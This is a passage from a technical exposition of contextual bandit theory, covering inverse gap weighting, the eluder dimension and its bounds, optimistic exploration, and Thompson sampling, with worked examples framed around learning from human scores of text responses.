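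The factor A comes from adding up the losses from exploration. If a candidate's predicted reward is g below the best, choosing it with probability 1/(K + γg) adds g/(K + γg), which is always less than 1/γ, to the round's predicted loss. With K candidates, that loss is less than K/γ. A larger γ reduces it, but the learner then tests the other candidates less often, so errors in their predicted rewards can add more regret. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves that under this rule, called inverse gap weighting, a round's regret is at most K/γ plus γ times the squared error of the predictions, up to constants.

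A good regression method for a finite class keeps the total squared error at around log|F|. Since K is at most A, the regret over T rounds is then at most on the order of

AT/γ + γ log|F|,

which is smallest when γ = √(AT/log|F|). The result is a regret of order √(AT log|F|). Foster and colleagues prove that AdaCB achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

With ten responses, a million reward functions and a million rounds, the expression gives about 11,800, or 1.2 per cent of the largest possible regret. But it grows with the number of responses, A, and above about 72,000 responses it exceeds a million, the regret of a learner that earns nothing. There are 2.5 billion possible texts of just two word-pieces.

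AdaCB has a second guarantee for problems where the best response to each prompt beats every other by at least some gap Δ. Its regret is then at most on the order of θ_val · A · log|F| / Δ, which barely grows with T. This bound still contains A, and the gap assumption is doubtful for text because changing a comma usually leaves a response about as good as before. Δ is then close to zero, which makes the bound very large. In the class with one rewarded response, Δ is 1, but θ_val is N − 1, so the number of responses enters the bound through both θ_val and A.

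The computing time also grows. To find the candidates for one prompt, AdaCB must solve a number of regression problems roughly proportional to A even when the class is convex, and more when it isn't.

Foster and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They wanted to know how prompts affect the best possible regret, a question they consider hard enough with only two actions. They did not try to find the best dependence on A or address infinite action sets, and they left the interplay between contexts and actions as an open problem.

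### What a better exploration rule can fix

In the class with one rewarded response, no exploration rule can do much better than choosing uniformly among the untried responses. AdaCB already comes close to this, because its candidates are all the untried responses and γ grows only with the square root of A. Zhu, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces*, note that for some classes every algorithm's regret must grow in proportion to the number of actions.

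*Bandits on Graphs and Structures* (Valko, 2016) gives a related lower bound for N actions with unrelated rewards. For any algorithm, some distribution of rewards makes the expected regret over T rounds at least 1/20 of the smaller of √(NT) and T. Whenever there are more actions than rounds, the learner loses at least 5 per cent of the largest possible total reward. Valko concludes that with exponentially many actions, the learner has to use some structure that connects their rewards.

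Some of the dependence on A, however, comes from the algorithm. Zhu and colleagues point out that general-purpose methods can get worse when actions are duplicated. Suppose there are two responses with predicted rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, and γ is 1,000. Inverse gap weighting over all responses gives the second one a probability of 1/102, just under 1 per cent. Now add 999 copies of it that differ only in the number of blank spaces at the end, and suppose that every function in the class gives all 1,000 versions the same reward. The learner has nothing new to find out, but each version now has probability 1/1,101, and together they are chosen 91 per cent of the time. Raising γ in proportion to the square root of A, as in the theory, still leaves them with 31 per cent.

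AdaCB would avoid this waste because it breaks ties consistently and would keep at most one of the identical copies as a candidate. But many near-copies can still become candidates if the functions in the confidence set differ slightly on which one is best, even though the choice between them hardly matters.

For rewards that are linear in d known features, Zhu and colleagues replace the even spread with an optimal design, which is a probability distribution q over a small set of informative responses. Let V be the average of φφᵀ under q. As in the proof that θ_val is at most d for linear rewards, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the squared error on a response with features φ is at most φᵀV⁻¹φ times the average squared error under q. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some q over at most d(d + 1)/2 responses keeps φᵀV⁻¹φ at or below d for every response, so the squared error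 on any response is at most d times the average under that q. With ten features, the design needs at most 55 responses, and a root mean square error of 0.01 under q guarantees an error of at most 0.032 on every response.

Their simpler algorithm, SpannerGreedy, samples from the design with a small fixed probability and otherwise gives the response with the highest predicted reward. Its regret grows like T^(2/3). SpannerIGW first rescales each response's features according to how far its predicted reward falls below the highest, so that it explores poor responses less. Its regret grows like √T. *Interactive Machine Learning* explains that the regret from exploration in a round then scales with d instead of the number of actions, A. Neither algorithm's regret bound contains A, and copies of a response make no difference because they have the same features. The weights can depend on the prompt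 in any way that a regression method, such as a neural network, can learn.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues on problems with thousands to millions of actions, the two algorithms typically did better than existing methods. Both algorithms need a subroutine that finds the response that maximizes a given linear function of the features. Fast methods exist for problems such as matching the nodes of a graph, and for searching a stored list of vectors. But no one can store a list of 10^470 texts, and when the features come from running a neural network on the whole text, the search lacks the structure that makes those methods fast.

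The reward that counts matching positions is easier in both respects. It is linear in 5 million features, one for each word-piece in each position, and the learner can maximize it by choosing the best piece for each position separately. The rewards that are positive for only one response are also linear, but only if every response has its own feature. Then d equals N, and the optimal design is uniform over all 10^470 texts.

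## What does the eluder dimension measure?

With linear rewards and ten features, accurate scores for 55 well-chosen responses limit the error on every other response. In the class where each function rewards only one response, a score of 0 reveals almost nothing about untried responses. The eluder dimension quantifies this difference for any class of reward functions. It is the length of the longest sequence of responses in which the scores of the earlier responses never determine the reward of the next.

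Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in their 2013 paper *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* and explained its name with a story. A politician wants to hide her true position from a group of reporters, but each statement she makes must be new, meaning it doesn't clearly follow from her earlier ones. In this story, the eluder dimension is the number of statements she can make before the reporters know her position.

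### The definition

A point, written z, is a prompt together with a response. For a given tolerance ε, a new point is ε-independent of the earlier points if two functions in the class differ by more than ε at the new point, even though their squared differences on the earlier points add up to at most ε². Because this limit applies to the sum, the two functions must match more closely on average as the number of earlier points grows. With 100 earlier points, their root mean square difference on those points can be at most ε/10.

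The eluder dimension of a class F at scale ε is the length m of the longest list z₁, …, z_m in which every point is ε′-independent of the points before it, for a single ε′ of at least ε. In symbols, for each i there are functions f_i and g_i in F with

f_i(z_i) − g_i(z_i) > ε′ and sum over j < i of (f_i(z_j) − g_i(z_j))² ≤ ε′².

The definition allows any ε′ ≥ ε so that the dimension never decreases as ε falls. A smaller tolerance makes the first condition easier to meet but the second one harder, so if the definition used only ε, the longest list could get shorter as ε falls.

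Russo and Van Roy modelled the eluder dimension on the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest list of vectors in which none is a linear combination of those before it. Their definition replaces linear combinations with approximate prediction, so it also applies to non-linear functions.

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, set every g_i to the true reward function R, then take the largest value over all possible choices of R. This version of the dimension is never larger than the original, and they note that it suffices for every use of the dimension in the literature. The examples below use this version.

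### Earlier points or all other points

The scale-sensitive star number of Foster and colleagues differs from this version only in summing the squared differences over all the other points on the list, including later ones.

The star number, s, suits a learner whose inputs arrive at random. Among t random inputs, there may be some whose labels the other t − 1 labels don't determine. For each of these, some classifier is wrong there and right on all the others, so together they form a star and there are at most s of them. Since the inputs came in random order, the chance that the latest one is in the star is at most s/t. This generalises the figure of 2/t for cut-offs on the unit interval. Summing s/t over n inputs gives about s·log n requested labels, in line with the rate quoted for CAL in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024).

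The argument fails when the learner chooses its own points, because the latest point is no longer equally likely to be any of the t points. A point can be uncertain when the learner tries it even if a later score would have made it redundant. The learner has only the earlier scores when it chooses, so the eluder dimension uses only those to determine whether a point is uncertain.

The eluder dimension can be much larger than the star number when the reward depends on a cut-off. Suppose the possible responses to a prompt are explanations with 1, 2, …, n worked examples. The reward is 1 if there are enough examples and 0 otherwise, but the learner doesn't know how many are enough. There are n + 1 possible reward functions, including one under which even n examples are too few. If the learner tries the explanation with one example and gets 0, it still doesn't know the reward for two. If it tries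 two and gets 0 again, it doesn't know the reward for three, and so on up to n. The eluder dimension is therefore n, while the star number is 2.

A sensible learner would do much better by trying n examples first, since no response can have a higher reward, or by finding the cut-off with binary search. The eluder dimension doesn't reflect these options because it is based on the worst order of points. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* describes this order as chosen by an imagined "eluder" who wants to keep showing the learner points it understands poorly for as long as possible.

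Real learners can follow the bad order too. Suppose a learner always picks a response that could still have a reward of 1, and breaks ties in favour of the shortest. If only the response with n examples is good enough, this learner gets a reward of 0 in each of its first n − 1 rounds. If it broke ties in favour of the longest response instead, it would get a reward of 1 in every round.

### Linear rewards with two features

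With exact scores and no tolerance, the eluder dimension of linear rewards is the number of features, d, because the scores of d responses with linearly independent feature vectors determine all the weights.

A tolerance allows longer lists. Suppose there are two features, ε is 0.1, all feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, and both true weights are 0, so that a rival's predicted reward is also its error. Li and colleagues use a construction that doubles one feature at each step. With these numbers, it begins as follows.

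| Features of the response | Rival's weights | Rival's error here | Sum of its squared errors on earlier responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/8, 0) | (0.96, 0) | 0.12 | 0 |
| (1/4, 0) | (0.48, 0) | 0.12 | 0.0036 |
| (1/2, 0) | (0.24, 0) | 0.12 | 0.0045 |
| (1, 0) | (0.12, 0) | 0.12 | 0.0047 |

Each rival is wrong by more than 0.1 at its own response, and its squared errors on the earlier responses add up to less than 0.01, as the definition requires. Repeating the four steps with the second feature adds four more responses, because rivals whose first weight is 0 make no errors on the first four responses. The eluder dimension at scale 0.1 is therefore at least 8.

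The list is long because the learner learns little from the early responses. A response with features (1/8, 0) multiplies the first weight by only 1/8, so even a weight of 0.8 stays within the tolerance. If the learner had started with (1, 0), the other three responses in the table would have added nothing. Each halving of ε allows one more response per feature, so the list grows in proportion to d log(1/ε) for d features.

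It can't grow faster than that. The proof, which *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* gives in full and Li and colleagues refine slightly, tracks the determinant of a matrix. Let all weight vectors have length at most B and all feature vectors length at most 1. Write φ_i for the features of the i-th response on the list and u for the difference between its rival's weights and the true ones. The length of u is then at most 2B. Define

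V_i = λI + sum over j < i of φ_jφ_jᵀ, with λ = ε²/(4B²).

The rival's squared errors on earlier responses add up to at most ε², and λ times the squared length of u is also at most ε², so uᵀV_iu ≤ 2ε². At the new response the rival is wrong by more than ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

ε² < ⟨u, φ_i⟩² ≤ (uᵀV_iu)(φ_iᵀV_i⁻¹φ_i) ≤ 2ε² · φ_iᵀV_i⁻¹φ_i,

so φ_iᵀV_i⁻¹φ_i is more than 1/2. Adding φ_iφ_iᵀ to the matrix multiplies its determinant by 1 + φ_iᵀV_i⁻¹φ_i, which is more than 3/2. After m responses, the determinant has grown by a factor of more than (3/2)^m. But the feature vectors have length at most 1, so the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries rises by at most 1 per response, and this limits the determinant's growth. Together, the two facts give

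(3/2)^m ≤ (1 + 4B²m/(dε²))^d.

The left side grows exponentially in m and the right side only as a power of m, so m is at most of order d log(B/ε).

For two features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the inequality fails for all m ≥ 45, so the eluder dimension is between 8 and 44. For ten features and ε = 0.01, it is at most 348. The proof does not depend on the number of responses, so the upper bound is the same for ten responses as for 10^470.

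The bound also extends to rewards that are an increasing function of a linear score. If the function's slope stays between c and C, the bound grows by a factor of (C/c)², apart from a change inside the logarithm. The same factor appeared in the bound on the value function disagreement coefficient.

### Small dimensions without linear structure

Li and colleagues use parity functions to show that a small eluder dimension is not just a sign that the rewards are linear in some hidden set of features, a possibility the results above leave open. Suppose each response has d yes-or-no properties, and the reward is 1 if the response has an even number of the properties on a secret list and −1 if it has an odd number. There are 2^d possible lists.

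In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the parity of the listed properties is a linear function of all d properties. If a new response is a sum of earlier ones in this arithmetic, their rewards determine its reward. At most d responses can be independent in this sense, so the eluder dimension is at most d. But writing the same rewards in ordinary real numbers as an increasing function of a linear score takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features. For 100 properties, the eluder dimension is at most 100, while the number of features is at least about 10^15.

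### One rewarded response

In the class of N functions on N responses, where each function rewards a different response, a learner who has seen only scores of 0 cannot predict the next response's reward while two or more responses remain untested. When one remains, the learner can infer its reward from the other scores. The eluder dimension is therefore N − 1 at every scale below 1. Russo and Van Roy give it as n for n actions, but their definition yields n − 1.

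For texts of 100 word-pieces, this is about 10^470. The eluder dimension correctly indicates that the class is hard, while the VC dimension, which is 1, does not. It requires only that, at each new response, one rival reward function consistent with the earlier scores predicts something different from the truth, even if not every pattern of rewards is possible.

Computing the eluder dimension doesn't make the search easier. For this class, any guarantee that grows with the dimension is as weak as one that grows with the number of responses.

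### What makes a sequence long

In the class with one rewarded response, the star number is as large as the eluder dimension. For cut-offs, the star number is only 2, which is too small to account for the long list. Li and colleagues attribute the list's length to the threshold dimension.

For functions with two possible values, the threshold dimension is the length of the longest list in which each rival f_i agrees with the truth at every point before z_i and disagrees with it at z_i and every point after. If the truth is that no number of examples is enough, cut-offs fit this pattern exactly. For instance, the rival for which three examples are enough agrees with the truth about one and two examples and disagrees about three or more. On a star list, each rival agrees with the truth again at every point after z_i, while on an eluder list it can agree or disagree at those later points in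 any combination.

| Class | Functions | Star number | Threshold dimension | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewarded response among N | N | N − 1 | 2 | N − 1 |
| Cut-offs on n points | n + 1 | 2 | n | n |
| Parities of d properties | 2^d | d | d | d |

Since star lists and threshold lists are both eluder lists, the eluder dimension is at least the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension. Li and colleagues prove that it is at most 4 to the power of that larger number.

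The proof joins every pair of points in an eluder list by a line. The line is red if the earlier point's rival agrees with the truth at the later point, and blue if it disagrees. Points joined only by red lines form a star list, and points joined only by blue lines form a threshold list. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that any 4^k points joined this way include k whose connecting lines are all one colour. For example, any six points include three such points. An eluder list of 4^k points must therefore contain a star list or a threshold list of length k.

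So when the eluder dimension is infinite, the star number or the threshold dimension is also infinite. The relation is loose for finite values, since an eluder dimension of 4^10, about a million, guarantees only a star or threshold list of length 10. Li and colleagues also prove that for every N, some class has eluder dimension N while its star number and threshold dimension are both below a constant times log N. Their proof chooses functions at random and doesn't give an explicit example.

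The threshold dimension is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes when inputs arrive in the worst order and it learns the right label after each guess. A class therefore has a finite eluder dimension only if a learner can do well both when it chooses which random inputs to have labeled and when someone else picks the inputs to mislead it.

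### Counting version spaces and functions

For classifiers, the eluder dimension is the largest number of labels that CAL could request, over all orders of the inputs and all possible truths. CAL requests a label when the new input is in the disagreement region of the current version space. Hanneke points out that an eluder list is a sequence in which every point is in the disagreement region left by the points before it, so CAL would request a label for every point in the list. For cut-offs on the unit interval, CAL requests about 18 labels for 10,000 inputs in random order. If the inputs move steadily towards the true cut-off from below, it requests all 10,000.

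Each requested label removes at least one classifier, so an eluder list produces a chain of strictly shrinking version spaces. Hanneke proves that the number of steps in the longest such chain equals the eluder dimension. The length of the longest chain in a collection of sets is the collection's threshold dimension, so the eluder dimension of a class equals the threshold dimension of its version spaces. Similarly, for any truth in the class, the star number equals the VC dimension of the collection of version spaces that this truth can produce.

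Hanneke also bounds the eluder dimension by the number of functions in the class, written |F|. If each function takes one of k values at every point, then

log_k |F| ≤ eluder dimension ≤ |F| − 1.

The lower bound has a short proof. At any point where the functions disagree, they take at most k different values, so at least 1/k of them share a value. We suppose that this value is the true one and repeat with the functions that share it, until only one function is left. Each step keeps at least 1/k of the remaining functions, so this takes at least log_k |F| steps, and each step adds a point to the list.

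Each bound is exact for some classes. A class of 2^d parity functions has eluder dimension d, the smallest possible for its size, while a class of N functions that each reward a single response has the largest possible, N − 1. For any class of 10^470 functions with two-valued rewards, the eluder dimension is between 1,561 and about 10^470, depending only on the class's structure.

The lower bound also implies that an infinite class has an infinite eluder dimension if its functions take only finitely many values at each point. Hanneke shows that such a class even has a single infinite eluder list. Examples are the set of all cut-offs on the unit interval and the set of all intervals.

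### Why real-valued rewards need a scale

This result does not apply to linear rewards, because their values at a point can be any real number. There are infinitely many linear functions of d features, but their eluder dimension is d when scores are exact and there is no tolerance.

But a dimension based on exact agreement can be misleadingly small. Suppose we add a different tiny constant, below 10^-300, to the rewards of each of the N functions that reward one response. No two functions now give the same reward to any response, so one perfectly exact score would identify the true function, and the eluder dimension without a tolerance is 1. A person's scores could never be precise enough to show these differences, though, so in practice the search is as hard as before, and the eluder dimension at a scale of 0.1 is still N − 1.

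With a tolerance, the number of functions is no longer the right measure of a class's size, because many of them may be almost identical. Hanneke replaces it with the covering number, written N(ε), which is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within ε of one of them at every point. For rewards between 0 and 1, the eluder dimension at scale ε is at least

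2 ln N(3ε) / ln( (4/ε²) · ln N(3ε) ),

rounded down, and at most 4·N(ε/4). Apart from the logarithm in the denominator, this resembles the earlier bounds, with the covering number in place of the number of functions.

In the class with one rewarded response, any two functions differ by 1 at some response, so no function can be within 0.3 of both. The covering number at 0.3 is therefore N, which gives a lower bound of 166 on the eluder dimension at scale 0.1. The actual dimension is about 10^470, but the bound holds for every class with a covering number at least this large, however its functions are arranged.

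If a function class has an infinite covering number at scale ε, its eluder dimension at that scale is also infinite. Hanneke notes that many common function classes have infinite covering numbers. A finite covering number is a strict requirement because the cover must closely approximate each function at every point, including points that random sampling would almost never reach. For linear functions with bounded weights and features, the covering number is finite, but its logarithm grows in proportion to d. The margin β of the confidence set depends on the same logarithm, so a richer class enlarges the confidence set and raises the lower bound on the eluder dimension.

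The explanation in terms of stars and thresholds carries over less neatly to real-valued functions. Li and colleagues give an example with N points in a row, where the true reward is always 0. Rival i predicts 0 before point i, about ε at point i and 0.99ε at every later point. The eluder dimension is N, but the star number is only 2 because two later errors of 0.99ε exceed the limit on squared errors. The natural scale-sensitive version of the threshold dimension is 1 because an error of 0.99ε is slightly too small to count as disagreement in a threshold list.

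### A single ReLU

Neural networks can have enormous eluder dimensions even when they are very small. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is one of the basic parts of many networks. It computes a linear score and replaces any negative result with 0:

f(x) = max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ + b).

This is an increasing curve applied to a linear score, but the curve's slope is 0 wherever the score is negative, so the factor (C/c)² in the earlier bound is infinite. Li and colleagues show that this reflects a real difficulty.

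We can choose many feature vectors of length 1 so that the inner product of any two is at most 0.9. For each chosen vector u, the ReLU max(0, ⟨u, x⟩ − 0.9) gives u a reward of 0.1, since ⟨u, u⟩ = 1, and gives every other chosen vector 0. If the true reward is 0 everywhere, these functions form a star at any scale just below 0.1. Although each function has only d weights and an offset, together they act as a class in which each function rewards a single response.

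A high-dimensional sphere has room for a huge number of such vectors. If the weights and offset together have length at most B, the eluder dimension at scale ε is at least

(B/(4ε))^(d/2)

for every ε below B/4. With B = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 5^(d/2), which is 3,125 for ten features and about 10^35 for a hundred. Linear rewards with a hundred features and the same limit on the weights have an eluder dimension of at most about 2,600. The scale matters here because the rewarded regions are larger when the rewards are higher. With ε = 0.4, the lower bound for a hundred features falls to about 70,000.

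Li and colleagues prove this bound for the star number, so the problem doesn't depend on the order of the points and would remain if we replaced the eluder dimension with the star number. Adding functions to a class can't shorten its longest eluder list, so any class of reward models that includes all these ReLU functions, such as a class of larger networks, has an eluder dimension at least as large.

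The usual regret bound for optimistic exploration grows with the square root of the product of the eluder dimension and the number of rounds. With a dimension of 10^35, the bound allows the maximum possible regret in every round for at least the first 10^35 rounds. This doesn't prove that every learner must do that badly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* calls the exponential value "a bit disappointing" but notes that the dimension can be overly pessimistic, and that a different algorithm has a better guarantee for a single ReLU.

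## How does optimistic exploration turn that measure into a guarantee?

An optimistic learner, also called an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, judges each response by the highest reward that any function in the confidence set gives it. When the prompt x_t arrives in round t, the learner does the following.

1. Fit a reward function f̂ to all the scores so far by least squares.
2. Form the confidence set F_t, the functions that stay close to f̂ on the responses given so far.
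3. For each response a, find its upper value U_t(a), the highest reward that any function in F_t gives it.
4. Give the response a_t that has the highest upper value.
5. Observe its score, add it to the data and go back to step 1.

Suppose the confidence set allows response A a reward between 0.55 and 0.65, B between 0.3 and 0.8, and C between 0.1 and 0.5. The learner gives B, which has the highest upper value. If B's scores are high, the learner has found a good response. If they are low, the functions that gave B a reward near 0.8 drop out of the set, B's upper value might fall to 0.6, and the learner switches to A. It never tries C, because A's lowest possible reward is higher than C's highest.

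Here F_t is Russo and Van Roy's version of the confidence set, which contains the functions whose squared differences from f̂ sum to at most β. For a finite class, β = 8σ² log(|F|/δ), which is 36.8 in the earlier example with a million reward functions.

For linear rewards, the upper value has a formula. Let ŵ be the fitted weights and Φ the sum of φφᵀ over past responses. If the possible weights fill the space finely enough, the confidence set is an ellipsoid around ŵ, and

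U_t(a) = ⟨ŵ, φ⟩ + √β · √(φᵀΦ⁻¹φ).

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Say the learner has given 10,000 responses with features (1, 0) and 400 with features (0, 1), and the fitted weights are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 36.8, the bonus is 0.06 for features (1, 0) and 0.30 for features (0, 1), so the upper values are 0.66 and 0.70. The learner gives the response with features (0, 1), even though its predicted reward is lower. If the fit stays the same, the learner switches back after about 140 more scored responses with features (0, 1), because the bonus shrinks with each one.

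### One round's regret is at most one width

Let a* be the best response to the prompt, and let L_t(a) be the lowest reward that any function in F_t gives to a. As long as the true reward function R is in F_t,

R(a*) − R(a_t) ≤ U_t(a*) − L_t(a_t) ≤ U_t(a_t) − L_t(a_t).

The first inequality holds because R lies between the lowest and highest values at every response. The second holds because the learner chose the response with the highest upper value, so U_t(a*) can't exceed U_t(a_t). The right-hand side is the width w_t of the confidence set at a_t.

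So the learner can lose a lot in a round only if it was very uncertain about the response it gave, and the score it then receives is for that same response. The bound does not depend on the width at a*, so it holds even if the learner has never tried a* and knows almost nothing about it. If R is outside the set, the first inequality can fail, and the argument then guarantees nothing.

### How many rounds can have a large width?

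Write E for the eluder dimension at scale ε. Russo and Van Roy prove that the width at the chosen response exceeds ε in at most

(4β/ε² + 1) · E

rounds, however many rounds there are. The proof compares two facts about the rounds with a width above ε, which we can call wide rounds.

The confidence set limits how often earlier scores can leave a reward uncertain. In a wide round, two functions f and g in F_t differ by more than ε at the new point. Both are close to f̂ on the earlier points, so by the triangle inequality their squared differences there add up to at most 4β. Suppose the new point is ε-dependent (not ε-independent) on a group of earlier points. Since f and g differ by more than ε at the new point, their squared differences on that group must add up to more than ε². If the new point is ε-dependent on K separate groups, the total is more than Kε², so K must be less than 4β/ε².

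The eluder dimension, however, implies that the number of such groups must grow with the number of wide rounds. We start with K empty groups and go through the points from the wide rounds in order, putting each into a group on which it does not depend. Every group is then an eluder list, so it holds at most E points, and the K groups together hold at most KE. If there are more than KE wide rounds, some point must depend on all K groups when we reach it.

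If K is 4β/ε² rounded up, no point from a wide round can depend on K groups. So there are at most KE wide rounds, which gives the bound.

With exact scores, β is 0 and one group is enough, so there are at most E wide rounds. In the class where each function rewards a single response, this limit is N − 1, and the search can take that many rounds. Noise multiplies the number of wide rounds because the learner may need many scores to rule out a function that is wrong by ε.

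When rewards are linear in ten features and the weight and feature vectors have length at most 1, the determinant argument gives an eluder dimension of at most 224 at scale 0.1. With β = 36.8, the width exceeds 0.1 in at most 3.3 million rounds. In a run of 100 million rounds, the learner therefore loses 0.1 or less in at least 96 per cent of them.

### Adding up the widths

A bound on regret needs the sum of the widths, which follows from the count by ranking them from largest to smallest. If the k-th largest width is above ε, at least k rounds have a width above ε, so k ≤ (4β/ε² + 1)E. Solving for ε shows that for k > E, the k-th largest width is at most

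2√(βE / (k − E)).

The E largest widths can't exceed 1 each if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The others add up to at most 4√(EβT), because the sum of 1/√k over the first T whole numbers is at most 2√T. Widths too small to matter need separate treatment, since E grows as the scale shrinks. Russo and Van Roy therefore take E at scale 1/T² and note that widths below this add at most 1/T in total. The result is

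Regret(T) ≤ 1/T + E + 4√(EβT),

which holds with the same probability as the confidence set. Since β is proportional to log|F| for a finite class, regret is of order √(E · T · log|F|). AdaCB's rate was √(A · T · log|F|), so the eluder dimension has taken the place of A, the number of responses.

The guarantee also doesn't assume any distribution over responses or prompts. The counting argument works for any sequence of points, so the guarantee holds even if prompts arrive in the worst possible order. AdaCB's analysis, in contrast, assumes that prompts come from a fixed distribution.

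The next table gives the bound for a million linear reward functions of ten features, with β = 36.8 and the same limits on the vectors.

| Rounds T | Eluder dimension at scale 1/T², at most | Regret, at most | Share of the largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,521 | 948,000 | 95% |
| 100 million | 1,981 | 10.8 million | 11% |
| 10 billion | 2,441 | 120 million | 1.2% |

These figures do not depend on the number of responses, but they are very loose. Even after a million rounds of human scoring, which would be an enormous project, the bound would allow the learner to lose nearly all the reward. With only ten responses per prompt, AdaCB has the better rate, since 10 is much smaller than 1,521. The proof does establish how regret grows, and that growth rate is close to the best possible. For weights that vary continuously, both E and β are of order d log T for d features,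 so regret is of order d√T log T. Russo and Van Roy point out that no learner can improve on this by more than a factor of log T.

The square root also reduces the effect of curved rewards on the regret bound. The factor (C/c)² in the eluder dimension becomes about C/c in the bound, which is 38 instead of 1,400 in the earlier logistic example.

### Why not test wherever functions disagree?

Suppose the learner knows that one response has a reward of exactly 0.5. It knows only that each of a million other responses has a reward between 0 and 0.3. The confidence set has width 0 at the first response and 0.3 at all the others.

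A learner that tests wherever functions disagree will test all million responses. Each test yields at least 0.2 less reward than the response the learner already knows, so testing each response once adds at least 200,000 to the regret. One test each is also not enough to determine the rewards, because the scores are noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, reducing the error to about 0.05 by averaging takes a hundred scores per response, or 100 million tests.

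The optimistic learner tests none of the million responses whose rewards are uncertain. Their upper values are 0.3, which is below the known response's reward, so the learner gives the known response in every round and has no regret. The functions in its confidence set never come to agree on the million uncertain rewards, but this causes no regret because they all rank the known response first.

COAL and AdaCB would also skip the million, since they consider only labels or responses that could be best. Optimism applies the same idea without listing those candidates or spreading probability over them.

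Now suppose that each of the million responses could have a reward of up to 0.6, though none actually exceeds 0.3. The optimist must try them, and it can drop a response only once that response's upper value falls below 0.5. If their rewards are unrelated, it has to try all million, losing at least 0.2 of reward on each, or 200,000 in total. If their rewards are linear in ten features, each score also narrows the range of possible rewards for other responses, and the width-counting bound applies with an eluder dimension in the hundreds. So optimism avoids testing responses that cannot be the best, but it needs a small eluder dimension to limit its tests of the others.

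The regret bound can be far above the actual regret, as the original example also shows. With unrelated rewards between 0 and 0.3, the class has an eluder dimension of a million at any scale below 0.3, but the optimist has zero regret because it never tries the uncertain responses.

### Other goals with the same widths

The proof depends on little besides widths, so it carries over to other ways of valuing a response. *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (Dey, Bhore and Ghosh, 2026) replaces the average reward with a value from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people weigh risks. In the paper's example, many people prefer a policy that certainly saves 200 lives to one with a 35 per cent chance of saving 600, though the risky policy saves 210 on average. When a response's mean reward changes, its prospect-theory value changes by at most twice as much, so the relevant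 widths at most double and regret grows at the same rate in T as before.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh analyze learners that sample from a range of good responses. In their target distribution, the probability of response a is proportional to μ(a) · exp(ηR(a)), where μ is a base distribution and η controls how strongly the reward R counts. Their optimistic learner samples from the same formula with U_t in place of R. They measure regret by reward minus a penalty for moving away from μ, and show that this regret is at most on the order of η times the sum of the squared widths.

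By the ranking argument, the k-th largest squared width is at most 4βE/(k − E), so squaring the widths reduces the bound on their sum from a multiple of √T to a multiple of log T. A small error in the rewards only slightly shifts the probabilities of a smooth target, but it can completely change which response ranks first. The advantage shrinks as η grows and the target approaches always giving the best response. Ignoring constants, at η = 100 the logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the √T bound only after about 117,000 rounds.

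Regret can also be lower when the best response almost never fails. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) study an optimistic learner for costs between 0 and 1. The learner picks the response with the lowest cost under any surviving function. They build the confidence set from a logarithmic loss instead of squared error. The main term of their regret bound is proportional to the square root of the best response's average cost, so the term is five times smaller when that cost is 0.01 than when it is 0.25.

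They found that the ordinary eluder dimension can cancel this gain for logistic models, because it can grow exponentially with the range of the scores. They therefore count only eluder lists whose rivals lie close to the truth, which moves the exponential factor into a part of the bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. However, their proof of exponential growth has little bearing on models of ordinary size, because its exponent is at most the number of features divided by 4,300.

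### Thompson sampling

The optimist must search jointly over all functions in the confidence set and all responses, which often takes too much computation. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, replaces the search over functions with a random draw. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each score. In every round, it draws one function from the updated distribution, called the posterior, and gives the response that this function ranks first.

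Thompson sampling therefore chooses each response with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. If functions that rank B first have a combined posterior probability of 20 per cent, the learner chooses B with probability 20 per cent. In the original example with a million poor responses, no possible function ranks any of them first, so Thompson sampling never chooses them, and neither does the optimistic learner.

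Its regret has nearly the same proof. Whatever a_t is, as long as the truth is in the confidence set,

R(a*) − R(a_t) ≤ w_t + [U_t(a*) − U_t(a_t)].

The bracket is never positive for the optimist. It can be positive under Thompson sampling, but it averages zero. This is because the learner draws its function from the posterior distribution of the true function, so a* and a_t have the same distribution given the data so far. The expected regret is therefore at most the expected sum of widths, plus a small amount for the chance that the true function lies outside the set.

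The learner never computes a confidence set, which is used only in this proof. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* calls this a crucial advantage. A UCB algorithm explores too much if its confidence set is larger than necessary. The bound for Thompson sampling holds for every choice of confidence set, including the best one. The paper suggests this is probably the main reason Thompson sampling did significantly better than several UCB algorithms in its simulations.

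Thompson sampling can also be much easier to compute than optimistic exploration. Suppose rewards are linear and the possible feature vectors fill a region bounded by flat faces. Finding the best response for one sampled function is then a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The bonus in optimistic exploration makes the upper value curve upwards, and maximizing such a function over the same region is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. For text, Thompson sampling still has to find the best response under the sampled function, which can take a lot of computation.

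The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it bounds regret averaged over the prior instead of regret for every possible true function. If the correct prior gives no function more than M times the probability that the learner's prior gives it, the average regret is at most M times what it would be if the learner's prior were correct. But M can be huge when the learner's prior gives the true function almost no probability.

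Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, extend the method to tasks with several steps, where a person only says which of two attempts is better. Their method's regret also grows like √T, in a bound that uses a version of the eluder dimension for multi-step problems. They found that the two attempts need not come from the same policy, and that pairing the newest policy with an older one balances exploring with using what the learner already knows.

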